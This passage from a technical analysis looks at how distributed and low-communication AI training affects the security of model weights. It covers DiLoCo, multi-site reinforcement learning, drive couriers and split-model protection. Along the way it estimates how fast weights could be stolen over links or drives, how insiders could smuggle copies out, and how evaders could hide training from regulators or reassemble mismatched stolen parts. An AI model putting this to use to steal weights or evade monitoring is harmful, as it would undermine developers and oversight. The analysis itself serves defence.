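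Decoupled DiLoCo, unlike step-by-step training, keeps running when a developer disconnects a site, though losing one of two equal sites would temporarily halve the developer's computing power. Google's team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year. With eight decoupled learners, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% in a data-parallel system that could also drop failed chips. The simulation covered hardware failures, but a deliberate disconnection should affect training in much the same way. A security team could therefore disconnect a site on weaker evidence of a breach.

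Reconnecting a site after a long absence is harder, because the site must first receive about 10 TB of weights and optimizer state. Google's procedure allows one full synchronization cycle for this. If the cycle is 500 steps, the transfer needs 32 Gbps, or 20 times the average training traffic. The developer would have to raise the link's limit and send the site a complete model just after it had reason to distrust that site.

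### What cheaper links encourage

Building fast fiber links takes money and time, which gives developers a reason to use few sites. Low-communication methods weaken that reason. Douillard says existing connections between data centers can provide the 2–5 Gbps used in Google's four-region run, and writes that the method "can tap any unused compute wherever it sits".

In Google's test with 12 temporary learners, the run took 62% of the usual time for the same total computation, and its text score was almost unchanged (60.7 compared with 60.6). Data parallelism with the same extra chips took 80% of the usual time. Developers therefore have a good reason to borrow chips from other sites whenever they are free, but each new learner receives the full model.

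Even a small site could hold that model. Training the trillion-weight example takes about 12 TB of memory for the weights, gradients and Adam's running averages. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* lists 13.8 TB of chip memory for one of NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 racks. Training also needs memory for activations, but two or three racks might be enough for a complete replica. A site that size would contribute little to a frontier run, but a thief would find the same weights there as at the largest site.

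*Orion-100B*, by the AI company Macrocosmos, points out that most decentralized projects so far, including Covenant-72B, have put the full model on every participant's machines. The company estimates that the eight GPUs required to join Covenant-72B cost about $50 per hour. Sharing the full model is acceptable for a project open to anyone, but a developer of a secret model would have to trust every operator with all of the weights. Macrocosmos presents its own 100-billion-weight project as an alternative to this design.

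Lower traffic may also change which network the developer uses. A company's general network is not practical for 35,000 TB per day, so step-by-step training practically requires a dedicated link. A flow of 17 TB per day could share a line with backups and dataset copies, where a stolen model would look like one more bulk transfer. On a dedicated link, lower traffic would instead make theft easier to notice, because an extra 2 TB in a day would add 12% to the expected traffic.

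*Beyond Training* (2026) goes further, describing the computing and bandwidth profile of a low-communication site as "indistinguishable from non-AI workloads". This is too strong as a general claim, since DiLoCo's exchanges stood out clearly in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test. It may be true if the sites spread out their traffic and mix it with other data.

Low-communication methods could also make stolen weights more useful. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) say in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that post-training, the later stage that improves a model's skills, is particularly well suited to scattered computers. A thief without a large data center might therefore be able to develop a stolen model further.

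### What governance researchers have found

Most research on the risks of low-communication training is about governments trying to monitor AI developers. In these studies, the developer evades controls, whereas in weight security it enforces them. The findings are still useful because they show how many sites might take part and how well outsiders could follow the traffic.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several sites, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes computers and no central organization is in charge. They identify several risks:

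- A developer could split a large run among cloud providers so that each part stays below a legal reporting threshold. They call this compute structuring.
- Regulators could find it harder to detect a run, especially if the sites disguise the pattern of their exchanges. INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and its operators could have made the interval longer or less regular.
- Powerful models could spread to more groups.
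- A fully decentralized run might have no operator whom a government could order to stop.

Providers might detect compute structuring from the amount of data that machines exchange and the addresses they contact, but this would be difficult unless the providers shared information. Because the system tolerates absent sites, it also lacks an off-switch. A site that a developer disconnects still has a full replica of the model, and an intruder who controls the site's machines could keep training that replica.

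In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) draws on this work and doubts that limits on networking would stop distributed training. He warns that if such training keeps scaling up, governments could lose, within a decade, the ability to detect frontier runs by their physical footprint.

#### A simulation of many small sites

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a simulation to estimate what a determined developer could train in secret. Each simulated site has computing power equal to at most 16 H100 GPUs, the reporting threshold in one proposed international agreement. In the main scenario, the sites communicate at 100 Mbps and train for up to two years.

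The simulation multiplies the computation the chips perform by several efficiency factors. For a model of 250 billion weights, taking 50 local steps between exchanges reduces the value of that computation by about 9%. Compressing updates 150-fold reduces it by 1%. Averaging updates from many sites usually causes the largest loss, leaving between 15% and 90% of the value. The simulation also corrects for small sites lacking the memory for large models, which forces the developer to train a small model on far more text than is efficient.

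The table shows the cheapest setup for several targets. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations after the efficiency factors are applied. The last column also includes the correction for small models.

| Training compute | Sites | Weights in the model | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 91 billion | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
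| 10²⁵ | 34 | 160 billion | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 250 billion | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 180 billion | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold and produce models as capable as those at the frontier. The simulation supports the conclusion about thresholds better than the one about capability. Its most expensive run is equivalent to an efficient run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Rahman considers this conversion too harsh for models trained on moderately more text than is efficient, but the model in this run would train on 51 times the efficient amount.

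The larger results also depend on long extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 replicas, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large, with up to 250 times as many replicas. Rahman's simulation also relies on the developer having enough fresh text and all sites finishing each round together. Because Covenant-72B did better than some of the original assumptions, Rahman raised the assumed compression from 16-fold to 150-fold.

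Rahman rejects bandwidth caps as a way to stop such a developer, because a government can't deny every suspect fast internet without also slowing ordinary households. But the simulation suggests that caps would greatly raise the cost of training where someone can enforce them. Reaching 10²⁵ operations costs $31 million at 100 Mbps and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbps. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* similarly estimates that tight limits on groups of chips would make even decentralized training at least 350 times less efficient. The company is evaluating its own design, so this estimate needs independent testing.

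A developer that owns its sites can enforce such a cap, but a connection fast enough for training is still fast enough to steal the weights. At 100 Mbps, one of Rahman's sites could send out the 160-billion-weight model, at 16 bits per weight, in about seven hours. Rahman also notes that a run with hundreds of sites needs many workers, any of whom might report it to the authorities. Some of those workers might steal the weights.

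#### Will such runs reach the frontier?

Several analysts doubt that scattered small sites will train the most capable models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes such training as technically feasible but unlikely this decade. The largest decentralized runs at the time had used about one-thousandth of the computation used to train the largest frontier models. The computation used in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold per year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in roughly five and a half years.

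Epoch AI doubts that the projects can gather enough chips to sustain that growth. Comparisons with Bitcoin and Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, suggest that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Frontier companies can afford more efficient data centers, so they have little reason to join the networks. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any technique that works.

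Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that fears about monitoring were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train frontier models, even across several sites, and governments can track their chip purchases. According to the article, reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored attempts at tasks, needs fewer exchanges between sites and could make distributed training more attractive.

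The newsletter Import AI (2025) predicted that decentralized training would undermine policies that assume only a few organizations can train powerful models. It also predicted a run with 70 to 100 billion weights by December 2025. Covenant-72B, which was in progress by then, was in that size range, but it used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, far fewer than frontier training runs.

The sceptics' view is mildly reassuring for weight security. It suggests that the most valuable models will stay at a few large sites, where strong protection is affordable. Those sites could still use low-communication training between them, which Google has already tested.

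### When the net effect is good or bad

For a developer already committed to two distant sites, low-communication training should improve security if the developer also reduces the link's capacity. Running DiLoCo over a 6 Pbps link adds little security, because an intruder could still use the idle capacity to send out the trillion-weight model in under 3 milliseconds. The developer also has to keep the link separate from other traffic, and log and check the updates. Under those conditions, stealing a model takes hours or days instead of seconds, which gives defenders a realistic chance to intervene. A single site would still be safer, since its cap on outgoing data wouldn't need an exemption for training.

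Low-communication methods probably hurt weight security if the developer uses the reduction in traffic to add sites. With the illustrative 5% annual risk per site, going from two sites to eight raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 9.8% to 34%. To keep the total at 9.8%, the developer would have to cut the risk at each site to about 1.3%. Better inspection of the links would help little, because a thief can also carry the weights out on a drive. If the developer rents the extra sites from outside operators, it is unlikely to keep the risk at each one as low as 5%.

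## Can sites train together without a continuous high-bandwidth link?

Even low-communication training normally needs a network link that carries several copies of the model per day. A developer could instead have staff carry updates between sites on encrypted drives. Alternatively, the second site could generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, which needs fewer exchanges. Splitting the model between sites still requires the link, but neither site holds all the weights.

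### Carrying updates on drives

The SL5 draft already requires encrypted physical media for transfers above an enclave's outbound limit. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative example of reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients this way once a day, but they don't report testing it.

The amount of data is easy to handle. A 2 TB update for the trillion-weight model fits on one drive, and copying it takes about 17 minutes at an assumed write speed of 2 GB per second.

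The long interval is a much bigger problem. At 5 seconds per step, each site would take 17,280 local steps between daily exchanges, and a 100-day run would have only 100 exchanges. The original DiLoCo experiments tested intervals of up to 2,000 local steps. Perplexity rose 2.9% when the interval increased from 50 to 1,000 steps, and the rise may not stay small at 17,280.

Daily exchange would probably work better than training separately and averaging the models once at the end, but worse than ordinary DiLoCo. Long intervals between exchanges seem to degrade larger models less.

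A developer could also make each step larger. If a step used eight times as much text and took 40 seconds, a day would contain 2,160 steps, close to the longest interval tested. But beyond the critical batch size, the extra text would add little to each step.

#### Waiting for the courier

Shorter intervals help only if the drives arrive quickly. Suppose two equal sites train for t hours, then stop for d hours while staff copy, transport and check the drives. Their combined speed, compared with one site that never stops, is

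2t ÷ (t + d)

| Time per transfer | Training between transfers | Local steps | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.8 hours | 2,000 | 1.7 times |
| 4 hours | 2.8 hours | 2,000 | 0.8 times |
| 4 hours | 20 hours | 14,400 | 1.7 times |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 8,640 | The same |

The second site therefore adds nothing unless the sites train for longer than a transfer takes. With 2,000 local steps, carrying data on drives could work between neighboring buildings but not between distant regions. These figures also leave out any loss of quality from the long interval between synchronizations.

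The sites could keep training while the drives are in transit, but a four-hour trip would delay the updates by 2,880 steps, and Streaming DiLoCo tested delays of only up to 10 steps.

SparseLoCo's messages are small enough that a tightly capped link could carry one per day, which would make the drives unnecessary. But this too depends on whether training still works when sites synchronize far less often than every 30 steps, the interval in the Covenant-72B run.

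#### Custody and tampering

If sites exchange updates on drives, there is no fiber between them for an attacker to tap and no live connection. An intruder at one site would have to wait for the next delivery to send anything to the other. Staff would also have time to inspect each update before using it.

But each delivery can carry a full copy of the model past the egress cap. An insider who prepares the drives could write the weights to one in place of the update, or to an unexpected second drive. Rounding updates to 4 bits and using 0.5 TB drives wouldn't prevent this, because a 4-bit version of the model would also fit on one.

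The SL5 draft asks for "appropriate physical safeguards" but doesn't list them. Sensible ones include:

- numbered drives in sealed cases, carried by two people;
- encryption keys that travel separately from the drives;
- a count of drives at both ends, with an alarm if one is late;
- destruction of each drive after use, so that old ones don't accumulate.

A thief can't read a strongly encrypted drive without its key. Authenticated encryption also reveals changes made in transit. Neither protects against an intruder who alters the update before the sending site encrypts it.

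The drive's built-in software could also attack the computer that reads it. The draft includes a NIST control for inspecting equipment that has left controlled areas. The techniques it suggests for critical hardware include X-ray examination and electrical testing, but repeating them daily would lengthen every transfer. A simpler precaution is to read each drive on an isolated machine and pass only the expected numbers through a data diode.

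Checking the numbers in a daily update is harder, because repeating the calculation behind them would take another site of equal size a full day. If a simpler test rejects an update, the run loses a day of one site's work.

### Reinforcement learning with one training site

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pre-training and divides the work between two groups of chips. One group uses the model to generate attempts at tasks, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The other uses the scores of those attempts to update the weights. The generating chips then need the new weights, but they don't have to exchange gradients.

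Much of the research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If one of four attempts is correct, their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. Training then makes the correct attempt more likely and the others less likely.

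A second site can do most of the computation by generating the attempts that a model is trained on. In INTELLECT-2, a run by the company Prime Intellect, volunteers' computers around the world did this for a model with 32 billion weights. The paper *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation used about 4.5 times as much computation as training.

The training site sends far more data than it receives. In INTELLECT-2, it sent all 62 GB of weights to the generating machines with each update, which took 14 minutes on average. Each round used 4,096 attempts. If every attempt were 10,000 tokens long, the run's highest target length, and each token took 4 bytes, the text sent back would come to about 160 MB, or less than 0.3% of the size of the weights.

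#### Why weight updates can be much smaller

INTELLECT-2 sent complete copies of the weights, but newer systems send only the weights that have changed. This works because the generating machines store weights at low precision. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight usually disappears in rounding.

A weight of 0.019, a typical size, has to move by about 0.00007 before its 16-bit value changes. One reinforcement learning update moves it by around 0.000003, so it would take about 25 updates in the same direction to change the value the generating machines use. The training site keeps a 32-bit copy of the weight, so the small changes still add up.

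Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights change with each update in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. On average, about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one update to the next, and the figure never fell below 98%. The gradients were almost entirely nonzero, so most weights stayed the same because the steps were small enough to be lost in rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) gives two further reasons: a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and the model's structure, which steers changes towards particular weights.

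The training site sends the positions and new values of the changed weights, and the generating machines overwrite the old values. This gives the machines exactly the same low-precision weights as downloading the whole model would.

| System | Weights in the model | Full copy | Usual update |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | 62 GB | 62 GB |
| PULSESync, from Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | 14 GB | 140 MB |
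| Hugging Face | 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | 20–35 MB |
| Pluralis | 8.3 billion | 9 GB | About 110 times smaller than a full checkpoint |

The Hugging Face figures come from the company's 2026 post *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket*. The post also reports that Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, measured updates of about 22 GB for a model with 1 trillion weights, or 2% of a full copy. Scaling up PULSESync's result gives a similar figure, 20 GB. The method has moved beyond small experiments. According to the same post, the company Cursor trained its Composer 2 model in one region and generated attempts in others, sending compressed updates through shared online storage after every step.

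Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes the Pluralis run, in which one NVIDIA B200 GPU did the training while 14 Macs in four countries, linked by ordinary internet connections, generated attempts at answering biomedical questions by searching research papers. The share of test questions the model answered correctly on its first attempt rose from 29% to 63%.

The run published a new version of the weights about every ten minutes. At that rate, 20 GB updates for the trillion-weight model would total 2.9 TB per day, about 1.4 copies of the model. Two sites synchronizing at every pre-training step would each send 17,280 copies per day.

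#### What a generating site must hold

A small update is useful only to a machine that already has the rest of the model. NVIDIA's *Remote Sparse-Delta vLLM Refit* requires both clusters to start with the same checkpoint. The model has to run all its layers to generate a token, so each generating site normally holds the full weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, this includes every expert, because any of them might be needed for the next token.

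Full copies of the model also have to cross the link from time to time. In its run, Pluralis published one with every twentieth version, so that a new machine could download it and apply the updates since. Hugging Face's system publishes one at every tenth synchronization by default. If a developer puts these files in shared storage, anyone who can read and decrypt them has the current model, so the storage needs the same protection as the sites.

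The uneven traffic still offers a security advantage. The fast connection can run through a data diode that lets weights into the generating site but nothing out. The attempts can return over a separate, slow path with a strict cap.

INTELLECT-2's shorter run collected enough attempts for a batch in about 22 minutes. At that pace, the estimated 160 MB per batch adds up to roughly 11 GB of returning text per day. A thief limited to that volume would need about six months to send out the trillion-weight model. A frontier run might produce far more text, and with ten times as much, the theft would take less than three weeks.

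Predictive text compression could lower the cap again, and it should work especially well here because the training site has the model that wrote the attempts. The SL5 draft suggests saving bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, but that wouldn't suit this arrangement because the training site needs the complete attempt.

The training site remains the weaker point because it has to send weights to the generating site regularly. That link needs an exemption from the egress cap.

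#### Checking the attempts

A compromised generating site could damage the model by returning false attempts. INTELLECT-2 faced this risk from the start because anyone could join. Its generating machines recorded short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. A trusted machine then ran the finished text through the model and compared its calculations with the fingerprints.

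This check can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. It also tolerates the small rounding differences that make gradients hard to verify exactly. A developer could therefore check these attempts with much less computation than it would need to check updates from a second training site. The check may still miss data hidden in the choice of words, since a model can give many plausible answers to the same question.

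### Could reinforcement learning use one exchange per day?

Reinforcement learning takes fewer steps per day than the pre-training example. The Pluralis run made an update about every 140 seconds, or about 617 per day. INTELLECT-2 made eight updates per batch, or about 520 per day at the pace of its shorter run. Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) reports steps of just under five minutes for trillion-weight models, or about 300 per day. With a daily exchange, there would therefore be several hundred updates between new versions, compared with 17,280 in the pre-training example.

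If exchanges are infrequent, the site that generates attempts keeps using old weights. Its attempts then come from an earlier version of the model and may be poor training material for the current one.

Short delays don't seem to harm training. Jaghouar and colleagues tested delays of up to four training steps on a model with 1.5 billion weights and saw no drop in reward. They used a delay of two steps in the main run.

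*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) provides the best evidence for much longer delays. It reports training runs of 4,096 updates with only four rounds of generation, so each set of attempts was used for 1,024 updates. The method matched or beat ordinary GRPO in mathematics tests on four of five models.

They had to change GRPO to achieve this. For each token, GRPO calculates

ratio = probability under the current weights ÷ probability under the weights that generated it

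Ordinary GRPO limits the influence of tokens with ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2. With old attempts, more and more tokens fell outside this range, and learning stalled at a lower accuracy. Widening the range to 0 to 5 let the model learn quickly at first, but training later collapsed.

Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to below-average attempts that the current model had become very unlikely to produce. When one token in such an attempt was almost impossible, the method still adjusted the tokens after it, even though the model would hardly ever reach them. The solution was to ignore a below-average attempt entirely if any token's ratio was below a tiny threshold, such as 0.0001.

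Other results are mixed:

- *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports nearly constant accuracy, between 46.3% and 46.6%, when a model with 1.7 billion weights went 8 to 128 updates between exchanges.
- *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested as the number of updates per set of attempts rose from 4 to 16.
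- Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, found that the highest safe learning rate falls in proportion to the interval. Going from 16 to 512 updates would require a learning rate 32 times lower.

The last result would be a serious problem for daily exchange, because if the learning rate has to fall as fast as the number of updates rises, the extra updates may not let the model learn any more between exchanges. But Song and colleagues tested ordinary GRPO, without the kind of correction that Tian and colleagues used. They also found that a lower learning rate can merely postpone a collapse, so a short successful test doesn't show that a setting is safe.

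Daily exchange between sites therefore looks plausible for reinforcement learning, but only with a training method designed to learn from attempts generated by older versions of the model. The evidence comes from small models, mostly on mathematics problems. Daily exchange may work less well for long tasks that use software tools.

Keeping both sites busy would also increase the delay. Tian and colleagues generated a set of attempts, then trained on it, so if each step ran at its own site, one site would always be idle. If both sites worked at the same time, the training site would use attempts generated the day before. With 500 updates per day, those attempts would be 500 to 1,000 updates old when used, instead of 0 to 500.

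#### A version that fits the SL5 draft

Suppose staff carry a drive with new weights from the training site to the generating site once a day. Sending only the changed weights over a network would probably not replace the drive. Earlier research cited by Miahi and Belilovsky found that 5–30% of weights changed between widely spaced checkpoints. For the trillion-weight model, the new values alone would take up 100–600 GB, well above the limit of 20 GB per day at which stealing the weights would take 100 days.

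The attempts could return through the wider SL5 network if they fit within the generating site's outbound limit. This appears to satisfy the draft's ban on direct network links between enclaves, and drives would need to travel in only one direction.

Thiergart and colleagues suggested something more demanding, a daily exchange of gradients, which implies that several sites update the weights. This has less support. Miahi and Belilovsky got DiLoCo to work with reinforcement learning and describe their work as the first demonstration of this for language models. Their PULSELoCo method achieved similar results to DiLoCo with updates more than 17 times smaller, but the sites took only eight local steps between exchanges, while a daily exchange would require several hundred.

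### Splitting the model between sites

Pipeline parallelism gives each site different layers, so a thief who copies everything stored at one site gets only part of the model. Pipeline parallelism still needs a continuous link between sites, unlike carrying data on drives or reinforcement learning that synchronizes daily.

For the trillion-weight model, 0.5 TB of traffic per step adds up to about 9,000 TB per day in each direction. Compression might reduce this greatly. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, by Snewin, describes training a 7.5-billion-weight model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs connected over the internet. Without compression, the activations for one 4,000-token sequence took up 67 MB and would have taken about five seconds to send over a 100 Mbps connection.

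Pluralis reduced this about 100-fold by restricting certain weight matrices so that the activations always lie within a small set of directions. The sites can then send far fewer numbers for each activation and still reconstruct it exactly. Snewin reports performance similar to a standard model at about 8 billion weights. If the same ratio held for the trillion-weight model, each site would send about 90 TB per day, or 8 Gbps on average. A link of that speed is manageable, but it could still carry a 2 TB model in about 33 minutes.

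The split also has to continue after training. If the developer assembles the finished model at one site, that site holds all the weights again. If the model stays split, every new token requires a round trip between the sites. At the 21 milliseconds NVIDIA measured for a round trip between Chicago and Virginia, an answer of 10,000 tokens would take an extra three and a half minutes.

#### How Unextractable Protocol Models work

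An intruder could steal one part of a split model now and the other part months later. Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs), developed at Pluralis, are designed to make parts stolen at different times incompatible. Each site holds one stage, a group of consecutive layers, and neighboring stages regularly change their weights as follows:

1. One site generates a random matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹, and shares both with its neighbor.
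2. It multiplies its last weight matrix, V, by T. The neighbor multiplies T⁻¹ by its first weight matrix, U.
3. Both sites delete T and T⁻¹.

The model as a whole still gives the same results because the two changes cancel out:

VT × T⁻¹U = VU

With single numbers, suppose V is 2 and U is 3, so their product is 6. If T is 5, V becomes 10 and U becomes 0.6, and the product is still 6. If the next T is 0.5, V becomes 5 and U becomes 1.2. A thief who took V after the first change and U after the second would have 10 and 1.2, whose product is 12 instead of 6.

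In a real model, correcting the mismatch requires a large matrix instead of one number. Most language models also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so changes at either end of a stage affect weights throughout it.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model with about 1 billion weights was answering requests, a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the response time, 0.1% to the traffic and 10% to the GPU memory. In training, a change every 100 steps added 1.6% to the time and less than 1% to the memory.

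Training quality was almost unaffected when T was a pure rotation, and three sizes of GPT-2 ended within 0.01 of their usual loss. Matrices that also stretched the values made training noticeably worse. The method needs a compatible optimizer, and Long and colleagues used Muon. All the tests ran on single machines that simulated a network, so they don't show how UPMs would perform between real sites.

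#### What UPMs protect against

Long and colleagues designed UPMs for large public projects. They assume that most participants are honest and that an attacker never controls every stage at once. The attacker can leave and rejoin under new names, however, and so collect different stages over time. If each stage depends on the changes at both its ends, the chance of getting a matching set is approximately

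n × (3pR)ˢ

where n is the number of changes so far, p is the attacker's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of each stage, and S is the number of stages. With p = 1%, R = 5 and S = 20, the chance is about 3 in 100 billion even after a million changes. With only two stages, the formula predicts a success after about 44 changes, or 22 minutes at one every 30 seconds.

The formula doesn't apply directly to a developer's own sites, because they don't swap stages at random. But it shows that much of the protection comes from having many stages. If a developer has two sites, an intruder who controls both at once immediately gets a matching set.

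Long and colleagues also tested whether a thief could repair mismatched parts with more training. Repairing a model with about 1 billion weights took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a similar model from scratch. That is a strong result for the design they tested, in which every layer was a separate stage and no two neighboring stages matched.

Two halves stolen from two sites would be mismatched in only one place, so the thief would have to find only a single matrix to connect them. At a width of 16,384, that matrix has 268 million entries, less than 0.03% of the trillion weights. Finding it would probably take much less compute than the 60% figure suggests, though Long and colleagues didn't test this case.

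If the same text passes through the model at both times, a thief who sees the activations can compare them to calculate the missing matrix, which may be even quicker. Long and colleagues consider this impractical in a public network and easy to prevent. It may be easier for an insider who can choose what text the model processes, although weight changes during training would make the calculation less exact.

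UPMs also don't protect complete checkpoints. If the developer stores backups of all stages in one place, a thief can steal a matching set. Long and colleagues add that a model nobody can assemble is harder to inspect for safety problems.

### Comparing the arrangements

The most promising way to use a second site without a permanent fast link between enclaves is to pre-train at one site and generate attempts for reinforcement learning at the other. This doesn't help if pre-training needs more power than one site can supply. Carrying drives between sites could in principle help with that, but only if training tolerates much longer intervals between synchronizations than researchers have tested. Splitting the model across sites protects best against the theft of a single site's contents.

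The traffic figures below are for the trillion-weight model.

| Arrangement | Traffic | Delay | Who holds the full weights | Evidence at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training with daily drives | 2 TB each way per day, or 0.5 TB at 4 bits | Up to a day | Every site | DiLoCo tests of up to 2,000 local steps, but none of 17,280 |
| Reinforcement learning with one training site | About 20 GB out per update, or up to 2 TB per day by drive; much less text back | Minutes over a network, a day by drive | The training site and every generating site | 32 billion weights over the internet (Jaghouar and colleagues); cross-region training at Cursor (Hugging Face) |
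| Pipeline parallelism | About 9,000 TB each way per day, or 90 TB with 100-fold compression | A network delay at every step | No site | 7.5 billion weights on over 1,700 GPUs (Snewin) |
| Pipeline parallelism with UPMs | Slightly more than an ordinary pipeline | Slightly longer than an ordinary pipeline | No site, and parts stolen at different times don't match | Single-machine simulations with small models (Long and colleagues) |
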